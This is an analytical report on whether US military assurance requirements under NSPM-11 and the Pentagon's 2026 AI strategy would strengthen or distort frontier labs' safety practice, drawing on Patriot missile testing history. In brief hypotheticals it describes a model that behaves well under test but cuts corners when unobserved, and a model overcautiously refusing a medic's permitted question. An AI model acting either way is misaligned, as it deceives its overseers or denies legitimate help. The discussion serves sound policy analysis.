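# Would military assurance requirements strengthen or distort frontier AI safety practice?

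## What military assurance and AI safety practice each try to achieve

Military assurance means gathering evidence that equipment will do what an operation requires and will not do what its users have forbidden. Armed forces have long done this for aircraft, radios and missiles. AI safety practice is much newer. It covers what companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do to keep their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) from causing harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior.

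Military assurance and AI safety practice came together in 2025, when the US Department of Defense began awarding large contracts to the leading AI labs. The department, called the Pentagon in this report, has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11 set out what assurance should mean for the AI that national security agencies adopt. People disagree about whether such demands will improve the labs' safety work or distort it. Some of that disagreement is about vocabulary, since "reliable", "robust" and "safe" sound similar but mean different things.

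### Assurance, reliability and the mission

Most of the evidence behind assurance comes from test and evaluation. Someone specifies what the system must do and in what conditions, then testers try it out and judge the results against those requirements. The usual abbreviation, TEVV, also covers verification, which checks that the builders followed the specification, and validation, which checks that the specification suits the job.

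A system is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, under given conditions, so reliability depends on what the requirement specifies. Suppose an army needs a truck that starts at five degrees above freezing. A truck that always starts at that temperature is reliable, but it may not start at thirty below. For that it would also need robustness, the ability to maintain performance when conditions vary, including in ways the designers did not plan for.

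Mission assurance is wider. It means confidence that a function an operation depends on, such as communications or fuel supply, will be available and working when commanders need it. A satellite link can be flawlessly engineered and still be unreliable if a single cable feeds the ground station, or if the company that runs the link can switch it off. Suppliers therefore count as a possible cause of failure, along with bad weather and enemy action.

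### What the labs do

A frontier model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of it, which gives the model abilities but no consistent way of behaving. In alignment training, developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on scores that people or other models give to its answers, to make the behaviour they want more likely. Alignment is the degree to which a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, including when no one is checking. That last condition is the hard one because graders can only reward what they see, and a model that has learned to please them may look, during grading, exactly like a model that behaves well everywhere.

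This training teaches models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions for making a nerve agent. Users can talk models out of these refusals, and models sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

A usage policy is a company's contractual limit on what customers may do with its product. It restricts the customer rather than the model, so it can forbid uses that the model would readily carry out if asked. The most relevant example here is Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, these terms would have restricted uses associated with the mass surveillance of US citizens or with fully autonomous lethal weapons.

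Labs also test models before release. In red-teaming, testers attack the model to try to make it misbehave. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Dangerous-capability tests look for abilities that people could misuse, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network. A worrying result is a reason to add safeguards or hold the model back.

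A military buyer may see a reason to buy in a result that a lab's safety team records as a hazard. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model in May 2026, while the administration was trying to ban the company from government work. The model had a reputation for significant cyber warfare capabilities.

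### The four terms in NSPM-11

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. The memorandum groups its policy under adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability, and orders an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Its three-sentence assurance paragraph combines quite different kinds of demands.

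The paragraph first requires agencies to assure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operates in accordance with law, policy and guidance. The next requirement is purely about mission assurance. Through contract clauses or other means, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of a system that personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Finally, the paragraph calls for rigorous testing to assure the confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability of AI systems.

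(The drafting leaves some doubt about whether government approval could excuse a company that disables a system, or only one that modifies it. The fact sheet issued the same day, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, applies the approval to disabling and degrading as well.)

A later part of the memorandum defines the four design terms, and each has a counterpart in the labs' own work.

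Reliability gets the standard engineering definition, performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Labs want this too, since a model that invents a source or loses track of a long task is unreliable by anyone's definition. In December 2025, the War Department offered its workforce a government version of Google's Gemini model and advertised its connection to Google Search as a way to make answers reliable and reduce such inventions (War Department, 2025).

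Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Red-teaming is largely a test of robustness, but labs and armies may care about different kinds of performance, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. A lab's red team usually wants to know whether the model's safeguards hold when a clever user tries to get around them. An army's testers may care more about whether the model's answers stay accurate when the data are incomplete or an enemy has tampered with them.

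Steerability comes closest to alignment. The White House defines it as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. This focus on internal behaviour is striking in a document about buying equipment, and alignment training is currently a main way of shaping it. The definition does not specify the objectives. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, addresses this in his half of a commentary with Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He takes the standard to mean "steerable to the commander's intent". An AI lab would probably define the objectives to include the user's wishes, but also limits that no user can lift.

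Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it as needed. Labs and armed forces both want someone to be able to step in when a model goes wrong, but they may differ over who. A lab that finds a flaw in a deployed model would ordinarily patch or withdraw the model. Under the assurance paragraph, a company supplying a system that troops depend on could not make a material change until the government agreed.

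The two communities' work overlaps more than their histories might suggest. Neither "alignment" nor "safety" appears in the memorandum, but agencies that took its four definitions seriously would have to study some of the same properties that alignment researchers study. The White House also told agencies to prioritise research into all four, and gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods.

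### Where the vocabularies part

A model that reads intercepted messages for an intelligence unit would be reliable by the memorandum's definition if testers gave it ten thousand tasks and it completed every one accurately and on time.

A model with ten thousand clean test results may still be misaligned. It may have learned to be careful when its inputs look like a test and to cut corners in live use, where nobody rechecks its summaries. The results are good evidence of how it behaves under test-like conditions, but weaker evidence of how it behaves when it can tell that no one is looking.

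Or suppose the model is exactly what it appears to be, and an officer orders it to identify the journalists who have been talking to a member of Congress. It produces a complete and correct list. The model hasn't malfunctioned, and the order does more harm when the model is better at its job.

A model with good dispositions can also fail military users. For example, it might be of little use to a medic because it refuses to discuss blast injuries when the question mentions explosives. Labs regard that kind of refusal as a defect too.

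Assurance and alignment are not necessarily opposed. Reliability means performing *as required*, and whoever writes the requirement could include "declines clearly unlawful orders" or "behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching". Refusing a clearly unlawful order would then count as reliable performance. Assurance in the full sense also covers what a system must not do. The definitions permit such requirements but do not make them mandatory, so much depends on what the Pentagon requires and whether its testers can check it.

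A bipartisan Senate bill would require large AI contractors to report to the Pentagon on their models' past evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In October 2026, the bill was still only a proposal.

### The Pentagon as a customer

The Pentagon's commercial relationship with frontier AI companies is recent and has grown quickly. On 14 July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The office could spend up to $200 million on each. CDAO (2025) said the contracts were for developing "agentic AI workflows" across a variety of mission areas. In these workflows, a model carries out a chain of steps instead of answering a single question.

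In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a web platform that offers commercial models to its roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026. Most of the intended work is office work; Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among the uses of the ChatGPT version.

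Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini all have clearance for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) says the Impact Level system exists to ensure that cloud environments for hosting data are safe and comply with policy. The clearance is therefore evidence about the environment that hosts the data. It is little evidence of how a model behaves, and how the Pentagon vetted Grok's behaviour is a separate question.

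Use has spread fast. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). He said the figure for the whole department was roughly 80,000 at the start of the second Trump administration. These counts are imprecise, since *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher official number a day later. By either count, more than half the workforce has used the platform.

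Errors would do the most harm in classified work. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its networks for secret data (Impact Level 6) and for its most highly classified systems (Impact Level 7, a semi-official term). Some accounts give seven companies and others eight, because the first press release that morning named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, and the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later. The official release, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now lists all eight. xAI is not listed by name because SpaceX has absorbed it (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). Several of the eight mainly supply chips or cloud computing rather than develop models. The stated aims go well beyond routine paperwork such as travel forms, and include helping to "augment warfighter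 decision-making".

Anthropic was not on the list, although its Claude models were already running on classified networks inside Maven, Palantir's military software system. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. By September 2026, about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other vendors, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael. A federal judge in California held that the Pentagon had acted illegally, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington let the exclusion stand in a ruling on a designation under a different law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

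### The question and three answers

Would the assurance requirements of a customer like this strengthen the safety practice of frontier labs, or distort it?

One answer is that military assurance requirements would strengthen frontier AI safety practice. Armed forces need equipment that works under pressure, have long experience of testing against opponents who cheat, and can make a contract depend on the test results. A lab that had to meet their requirements would build more reliable models that are harder to subvert, and would learn things about them that voluntary testing had missed.

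Critics of military work expect it to distort safety practice. They think the Pentagon will pay for capability, compliance and speed, and that labs will shift their effort to match. They expect labs to start treating refusals as faults to remove, and to put less effort into the slow work of finding out what a model does when no one is checking.

The Pentagon's argument starts from mission assurance. If a company can forbid a lawful use, or train a model to refuse one, the company may be able to choose when an operation fails. On this view, the restrictions that labs describe as safety measures are themselves a reliability risk, and assurance must include removing them.

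## The case that military testing would make frontier AI safer

People who agree on little else hope that defence testing would improve frontier AI. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, sees such testing as a strength of NSPM-11. In his half of the commentary with Horowitz, he writes that under President Biden the government tested frontier models through a civilian standards body, and companies took part voluntarily. The new policy brings testing in-house and "makes assurance a term of the contract". Nguyen thinks this will be worth little unless agencies can check the results for themselves, with independent evaluators, standard methods and a dedicated test range.

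The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of military adoption, fears that AI in warfare will cost many civilian lives. But it too prefers the military's test methods, and calls the labs' capability evaluations and red-teaming "a weak substitute" for them. It objects that the labs' tests don't establish whether a system is fit for a particular purpose. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. It argues that defence systems must meet assurance frameworks tied to established risk thresholds, and that "foundation models are no exception". The paper also warns of a race to the bottom in how the government now evaluates these models, so it supports the old standards but doesn't predict that the Pentagon will apply them.

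Others start from what a military stands to lose. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and the other half of the commentary with Nguyen, suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that the risks of AI could make decision-makers more careful about where they use it, including in early warning and strikes. He offers this as one plausible outcome among several. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, discussed an "always/never" dilemma in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Commanders want a weapon to work always when they have authorised it and never when they haven't. The "never" is a safety requirement, and armed forces had it long before AI labs existed. (Scharre also expects competition for speed to push people out of decisions eventually, so he is only a partial ally here.)

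### From a written requirement to a realistic test

Defence testing begins with a document that sets out what a system must do. The Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, is a good example because its record is unusually public. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army wrote an Operational Requirements Document for an upgrade called PAC-3. According to DOT&E's *PATRIOT PAC-3 Missile System*, the requirements document listed the threats the upgrade had to counter, such as stealth technology, electronic countermeasures and ballistic missiles, and required the system to work alongside other missile defences. A frontier model might be required to summarise intercepted messages in four languages without dropping any mention of friendly forces, even when a tenth of the messages are garbled.

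Developmental testing comes next, while engineers can still change the design cheaply. The Army tested each package of new Patriot hardware alone and then again as part of a complete system. The new missile's first flights did not include an attempt to hit a target. Checks before later flights found a capacitor that failed and a chip that lost its memory after a cold test, although both parts supposedly met military standards. Engineers traced the problems to tests that had not held the required temperature for long enough.

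In operational testing, troops use the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. J. Michael Gilmore, a former Pentagon test director, said one purpose was to help people in combat "understand what their equipment and weapons systems can and cannot do". These tests often reveal problems. The PAC-3 missile did very well in early developmental tests and then fell short in tougher ones in 2002, according to the Arms Control Association. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that of seven PAC-3 missiles in four operational tests, two destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch. A company that chose its own tests could have stopped after the early developmental ones and reported a success.

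The Pentagon's operational test office (the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E) judges the results. The President nominates the director, and the Senate confirms the appointment. Federal law requires the director to report to the defence committees of Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense, as DOT&E's *FY 2001 Annual Report* shows. A programme manager who dislikes a finding therefore can't easily suppress it.

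Operational tests come late, when a programme has little money or freedom left to fix the problems they find. DOT&E's *FY 2012 Annual Report* (2012) described involving testers while officials were still writing requirements, and designing for reliability from the start. For a frontier model, that would mean consulting military testers before training finished. A lab might find this intrusive, but it would give the testers a chance to influence the model itself.

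### One AI hazard in the safety grid

Alongside the tests, analysts look for ways the system could hurt people by accident. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) describes the method. Analysts list the hazards and grade each by the severity and probability of the accident it could cause. "Catastrophic" covers any death or any loss of at least $10 million. "Improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million.

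Suppose a frontier model summarises radio reports for an artillery headquarters and omits a line saying that a friendly patrol has entered a village. An officer reads only the summary and orders fire on the village. Soldiers could die, so the severity is catastrophic. If analysts expect such an omission to cause deaths sometime in the system's life, the probability is "occasional", and the hazard falls in the cell in bold.

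| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | High | High | **High: summary omits friendly patrol** | Serious | Medium |
| Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

The standard ranks the possible remedies. The best is to design the hazard out, perhaps by keeping the model away from anything that feeds a decision to fire. If that isn't possible, engineers could add a separate system that checks every target against the known positions of friendly units. A warning on the screen ranks lower, and training officers to read the original reports ranks lowest. Programmes should avoid relying on training and procedures alone when a hazard could kill. The standard also has a sixth probability level, "eliminated",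 for hazards that no longer exist, and training cannot move a hazard to that level.

If the separate check made the accident "remote", the risk would drop from high to serious. A named official with the proper authority would still have to accept and take responsibility for the remaining risk before the system exposed anyone to the hazard. A representative of the users would also have to agree formally.

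The grid fits software poorly, a problem acknowledged in the standard, because engineers can't estimate a program's failure rate from past data as they would for a pump. The standard therefore replaces probability with the software's degree of control, which is combined with severity to determine how much checking is necessary. For a model that informs a life-and-death decision, with several independent safeguards behind it, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture and design and carry out in-depth safety tests. If the model controlled the guns itself and nobody could step in, the programme would also have to analyse the code.

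A programme that skips this work must record the gap as a risk. In the artillery example, the manager would have to log a serious risk, then either pay for the analysis or ask for formal acceptance of the risk. Treating missing evidence as a mark against the system may be the most valuable thing the standard could bring to frontier AI. It is much less clear what analysing the design would involve for a model whose behaviour comes from training, which is part of the wider problem of what defence tests can measure.

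Even as written, the standard binds a contractor only when the contract calls for it, and any task beyond the general requirements applies only if officials name it. Its definition of a mishap also covers only unintentional deaths and injuries, so if a model worked perfectly in a deliberate atrocity, the deaths would not count as a mishap to be analysed.

### Why a military buyer might insist

Unlike most customers harmed by software failures, the Pentagon can write the specification, run the tests and refuse to pay. It also has a strong motive to do so when a failure would kill its own people or lose a battle. That motive is weaker when a mistake would kill foreign civilians, because the Pentagon bears less of the harm, so this argument gives little reason to expect that testing would protect them.

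Independent testing matters because labs have an interest in passing their own tests. AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* complains that only the providers of military AI know the details of how their systems perform in evaluations, and calls this a conflict of interest. An operational tester doesn't lose a sale when a model fails. But the tester works for the department that wants the model, so the separate reporting line to Congress is important.

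Military testers also assume that someone is trying to break the system. During a Patriot test that ran into 2007, the Army Research Laboratory acted as a hostile insider and found weaknesses in the system's defences against cyberattack. The operational test office considered this attack too easy a test because the Army ran it while nobody was operating the system. In *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, its account of that year's work, the office asked for attacks during operational tests to see whether soldiers would notice, respond and recover.

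The kind of test the office wanted would go further than a lab's usual red-teaming because it would also examine what happens to the operation after an attack succeeds. An attacker might, for example, plant false instructions in a document that a frontier model reads. Civilian models also read untrusted documents, so if a lab made its Army model better at resisting such attacks and put the same improvement into its public models, those would be safer too.

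Military buyers also have financial leverage. Nguyen describes lucrative contracts that include penalties, with termination as the last resort. Under a voluntary commitment, an outsider has nothing comparable to withhold. Nguyen predicts that what governments and other large buyers require over the next three years will determine which companies operate at scale for a generation. In defence programmes, test results can directly inform the decision to buy. According to DOT&E, data from Patriot's operational tests in 2017 supported the decision to put its newest missile into full-rate production.

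### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Despite its developmental and operational tests, the Patriot killed three allied airmen during the invasion of Iraq. Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew queried the aircraft electronically to identify it but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both men on board.

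The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes several simultaneous failures. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, although the battery crew needed to recognise only those Iraq might have. The Army had trained the battery crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

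On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how a precaution contributed. After the Tornado shootdown, units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to ready. He only meant to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and one fired an interceptor that searched for the missile and found White's aircraft instead.

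The Patriot performed very well at intercepting ballistic missiles, which was what the Army cared about most. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that eight of its nine engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles succeeded and that the ninth probably did. But in the same thirty days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past about sixty Patriot units. That created millions of possible encounters between aircraft and Patriot units, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

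Testing had missed part of this problem. The operational test office explained in its assessment for 2004, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, that the Army could test only one battery at a time because it had only one suitable simulator. White died after a misunderstanding between a battalion and its batteries, and tests of a single battery were unlikely to reveal that kind of failure. The office also wanted tests during large joint exercises, with many types of aircraft flying.

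The more general danger was known, however. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* cites a 1996 Pentagon report that found "very high" levels of friendly fire in tests from the early 1990s. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that a military spokesperson confirmed Patriots had targeted friendly forces in exercises in March 2000 and April 2002. Philip Coyle, who ran the operational test office from 1994 to 2001, told CBS that those in charge had focused on hitting targets and given less money and priority to the friendly fire problem. Hawley had warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode. The Army had taken that mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and used it in much more crowded skies.

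The Defense Science Board found three main faults. The identification system worked very poorly, Patriot units couldn't see enough of what the rest of the air defences saw, and their largely automatic operation didn't suit airspace full of friendly aircraft. The panel said the identification failures were "not exactly a surprise", since they had also occurred in many exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix them.

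Hawley reports that the Army added oversight to Patriot firing decisions, accepted that the system could be wrong, and taught crews to question its classifications. The Army also bought a second simulator, and in 2007 the operational test office noted that the Patriot worked much better with other air defences than it had in 2002. Training improved less, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that it was still too short. He added that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

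Defenders of the military approach can reply that all this is known because armed forces investigate their failures. Scharre, in his preface to Hawley's paper, treats the deaths as a source of hard-won lessons for later automated weapons. The Army asked Hawley's laboratory to find out what had happened and gave British investigators access to American witness statements. For years afterward, the operational test office published those of its recommendations that had not been carried out. A frontier lab that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model has much more control over what outsiders learn.

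The reply is good, although the openness had limits. The Defense Science Board released only a summary of its findings and classified the rest. The reply also holds better for finding faults than for fixing them. In 2013, a decade after the deaths, DOT&E reported that the Army had dealt with 14 of 21 outstanding recommendations. Testing in large joint exercises was still outstanding, and training was still inadequate for complex engagements. The upgrade tested in 2017 included work on identification and false tracks. DOT&E again found long-standing shortfalls in training and reliability, but the Army fielded the upgrade anyway.

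The Patriot's history is fairly good evidence that independent military testers would find dangerous behaviour in frontier AI that a seller might overlook or play down. It is much weaker evidence that the buyer would wait for a fix.

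## The case that military customers would pull safety work off course

Testers had years to find the Patriot's faults, and the Army then took years to fix them. In January 2026 the Pentagon set a target of giving its users new frontier models within 30 days of release. Critics of military work see the target as a sign that the department will reward speed, and they expect labs that want its business to bend their safety work to match.

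### The January 2026 strategy

In the Department of War's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told the CDAO to agree a schedule with vendors that would let the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. He made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models because he didn't want troops working with models that were months or years old. A vendor that wanted three months of military testing would now score worse on a main purchasing criterion than one that accepted three weeks, although Hegseth didn't order anyone to deploy a model that had failed a test. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told WashingtonExec (2026) that this was "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building testing and assurance frameworks.

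Hegseth also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with power to waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules not imposed by an act of Congress. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, take the board's power to cover testing, but Hegseth's wording is ambiguous. His sentence about the board doesn't mention testing. He lists test and evaluation earlier, among the areas where he wanted "blockers" eliminated, and it is unclear whether he thought testing was a blocker or wanted to remove whatever was holding it up. (A speech of his, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, has the same ambiguity.) The board can't cancel the operational test office's duty to report to Congress, because federal law requires it. The safety standard behind the hazard grid is not a law, so the board could presumably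 waive it. Tillipman pointed out that Hegseth mentioned no substitute precautions for when the board waives a rule.

Hegseth gave officials 180 days to add standard "any lawful use" language to every contract under which the department buys AI services. Under that language, vendors may not forbid uses that the law permits. He also said the department must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

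Hegseth also told his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define "alignment". An AI researcher would read this as a decision to tolerate somewhat misaligned models, but Hegseth may have meant agreement between policies, which is what "aligned" and "aligns" refer to elsewhere in the memorandum. On either reading, he ranked delay as the greater danger, five months before the White House ordered standard methods for testing the models.

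The memorandum is addressed to Pentagon officials and doesn't by itself change how labs train their models. The critics are right only if the Pentagon's preferences affect what the labs do. That could happen if the Pentagon favoured vendors that resist least, changed what "safe" means in the documents vendors must satisfy, or took up the time of the labs' safety staff.

### Choosing the more compliant vendor

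Suppose two labs offer equally good models, and one of them insists on a right to block certain uses. If the Pentagon buys from the other, the first lab loses the revenue and any say in how the military uses AI. Other labs may then drop similar rights before anyone asks them to.

The first half of this has happened. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic after the company refused "any lawful use" terms, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. Google followed in April with a contract for classified work. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that seventeen former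 national security officials argued in a court brief that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was in effect a warning to other contractors and AI developers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described this pressure to employees. He told them that some rival, probably xAI, would in effect offer to do whatever the government wanted. He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them" (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). The safety stack is OpenAI's layered set of technical controls on its models. If Altman is right, a lab can keep safeguards that annoy the government and still get its work only as long as the lab's models are better than those of a more obliging competitor.

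Hegseth's strategy includes modular systems whose components the department can replace at commercial speed. This has obvious engineering merits, but it would also make it easier for the department to drop a lab that refuses a request.

In June, the White House added a formal penalty through NSPM-11, which requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. Because the policies cover reliability and robustness as well as uninterrupted supply, an agency could in principle use the same power against a vendor whose model kept failing. Tillipman told Breaking Defense (2026) that she was waiting to see what the provision would look like in an actual clause.

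A fair amount of evidence points the other way. Breaking Defense reported in May that the Pentagon's Emil Michael gave two reasons for bringing in more companies. Anthropic hadn't wanted to work with the department on the department's terms, and relying on any single partner was irresponsible. A sensible buyer might have signed up several vendors for the second reason alone. In February, Google pulled out of a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, but it still got its classified contract two months later. Altman told his staff that the government was willing to let OpenAI build its own safety stack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026).

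So the Pentagon doesn't seem to be choosing whichever lab has the fewest safeguards. According to Tillipman, it accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of a vendor disabling the system mid-operation. This suggests the Pentagon mainly objected to vendors having a veto, rather than to safeguards in general. That is still a serious problem for a lab whose limits mean little unless it can enforce them.

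Labs also have to please their employees and users. After OpenAI's deal, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. Within days, OpenAI announced amendments that included a restriction on domestic surveillance. Tillipman thinks the new wording leaves the government too much room for interpretation, but public pressure moved the contract in the opposite direction from the one the critics predict.

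I think there is good evidence that willingness to accept the Pentagon's terms affects who gets the work. The further claim that labs have weakened their models' training or cut safety research to win that work is so far an inference.

### Changing what "safe" means

A customer can also distort safety work by keeping familiar terms but changing what they cover. In Hegseth's memorandum, the passage headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" covers diversity policy, ideological "tuning", truthful answers and the removal of vendors' usage limits. It contains nothing about accidents or human control, so a lab could comply with it using a model that nobody had checked for dangerous behaviour.

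Tillipman reads the demand for models without "usage policy constraints" as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. On her reading, the department would rather not rely on a model that refuses a lawful military request because of its maker's safety policy. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a similar clause that would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses on the basis of a vendor's "discretionary policies". A refusal that a lab had trained into its model as a precaution would then breach the contract.

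NSPM-11 also replaced a Biden-era memorandum that came with a detailed framework, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group. The older framework prohibited some uses of AI, singled out high-impact uses for more scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 has no equivalent. But critics were judging an unfinished set of rules, because the White House also ordered a new governance policy within 90 days and a joint strategy on AI risk management within 120.

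The redefinition is also only partial. NSPM-11 requires much more than protection against vendor shut-offs, and Nguyen and Horowitz call its four-part design standard precise. The worry is which parts officials will enforce. Anyone can tell whether a vendor has switched a model off, but checking whether the model's internal behaviour follows its instructions is a research problem. A contracting officer with little time will probably enforce the requirement that is easy to check, and "assurance" would then come to mean availability in practice, even though the definitions are broader. This is conjecture, though it fits how procurement offices tend to work.

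The vocabulary in government documents has clearly changed, but there is much less evidence that labs' own safety teams have adopted it. Google and OpenAI still say they oppose the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, although critics told Axios that the contract language behind those commitments isn't legally binding.

### Using up the safety staff

Selling to the Pentagon creates work that can take safety staff away from research. Software needs an authorisation to operate, which is official permission to run on a government network, and someone has to answer the reviewers' questions. The customer then asks for adjustments. Google's contract requires it to help modify its safety settings and filters on request, and the people who understand those filters best are likely to be safety staff. With a 30-day target, some of this work would recur with every new model. Researchers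 who do it would have less time to test whether the next model behaves differently when nothing suggests it is being watched.

This is the most speculative of the critics' mechanisms. The only direct evidence for it is a promise in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* that engineers with security clearances will help the government, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". OpenAI doesn't say how many researchers will be involved or what they would otherwise be doing. Their involvement may well be good for safety, since they can see how the model behaves in serious use. OpenAI also says that it had earlier held back from classified work because its safeguards weren't ready, and had been working hard on them since. If so, the prospect of a military customer may have led the lab to do safety work it would otherwise have done later or not at all.

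The Pentagon is also trying to reduce the paperwork. In October 2026 the Army launched Project Gatekeeper to speed up accreditation for software vendors, and it plans to use frontier models to make security testing even faster, according to Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*. Hegseth's strategy pushes offices to accept one another's authorisations, which would spare vendors from repeating the process.

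It is hard to argue at full strength both that the Pentagon will ask too little of labs and that it will bury them in requirements, though critics don't always notice the tension. A demanding customer would take up a lot of the safety staff's time, while a customer in a hurry would ask them for fewer documents and tests. The January strategy describes a customer in a hurry. The strongest argument that military work would distract safety staff is therefore about special requests, such as changes to filters, which could multiply even as formal checks shrink.

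### The labs as the source of the problem

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue the reverse, that the labs threaten the military's standards. Defence engineers had a demanding idea of safety long before frontier models existed, and Khlaaf and West fear that the labs' looser one will replace it.

Khlaaf and Myers West start by distinguishing risk tolerance, which is how much risk a society will bear, from a risk threshold, the measured level above which someone must act. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found this kind of analysis during the Cold War. He thought technologists in a democracy should measure risks and let others decide what is acceptable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people and a far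 lower design target. Khlaaf and Myers West stress that he did this during an arms race, so they don't accept competition with China as an excuse for not setting such limits.

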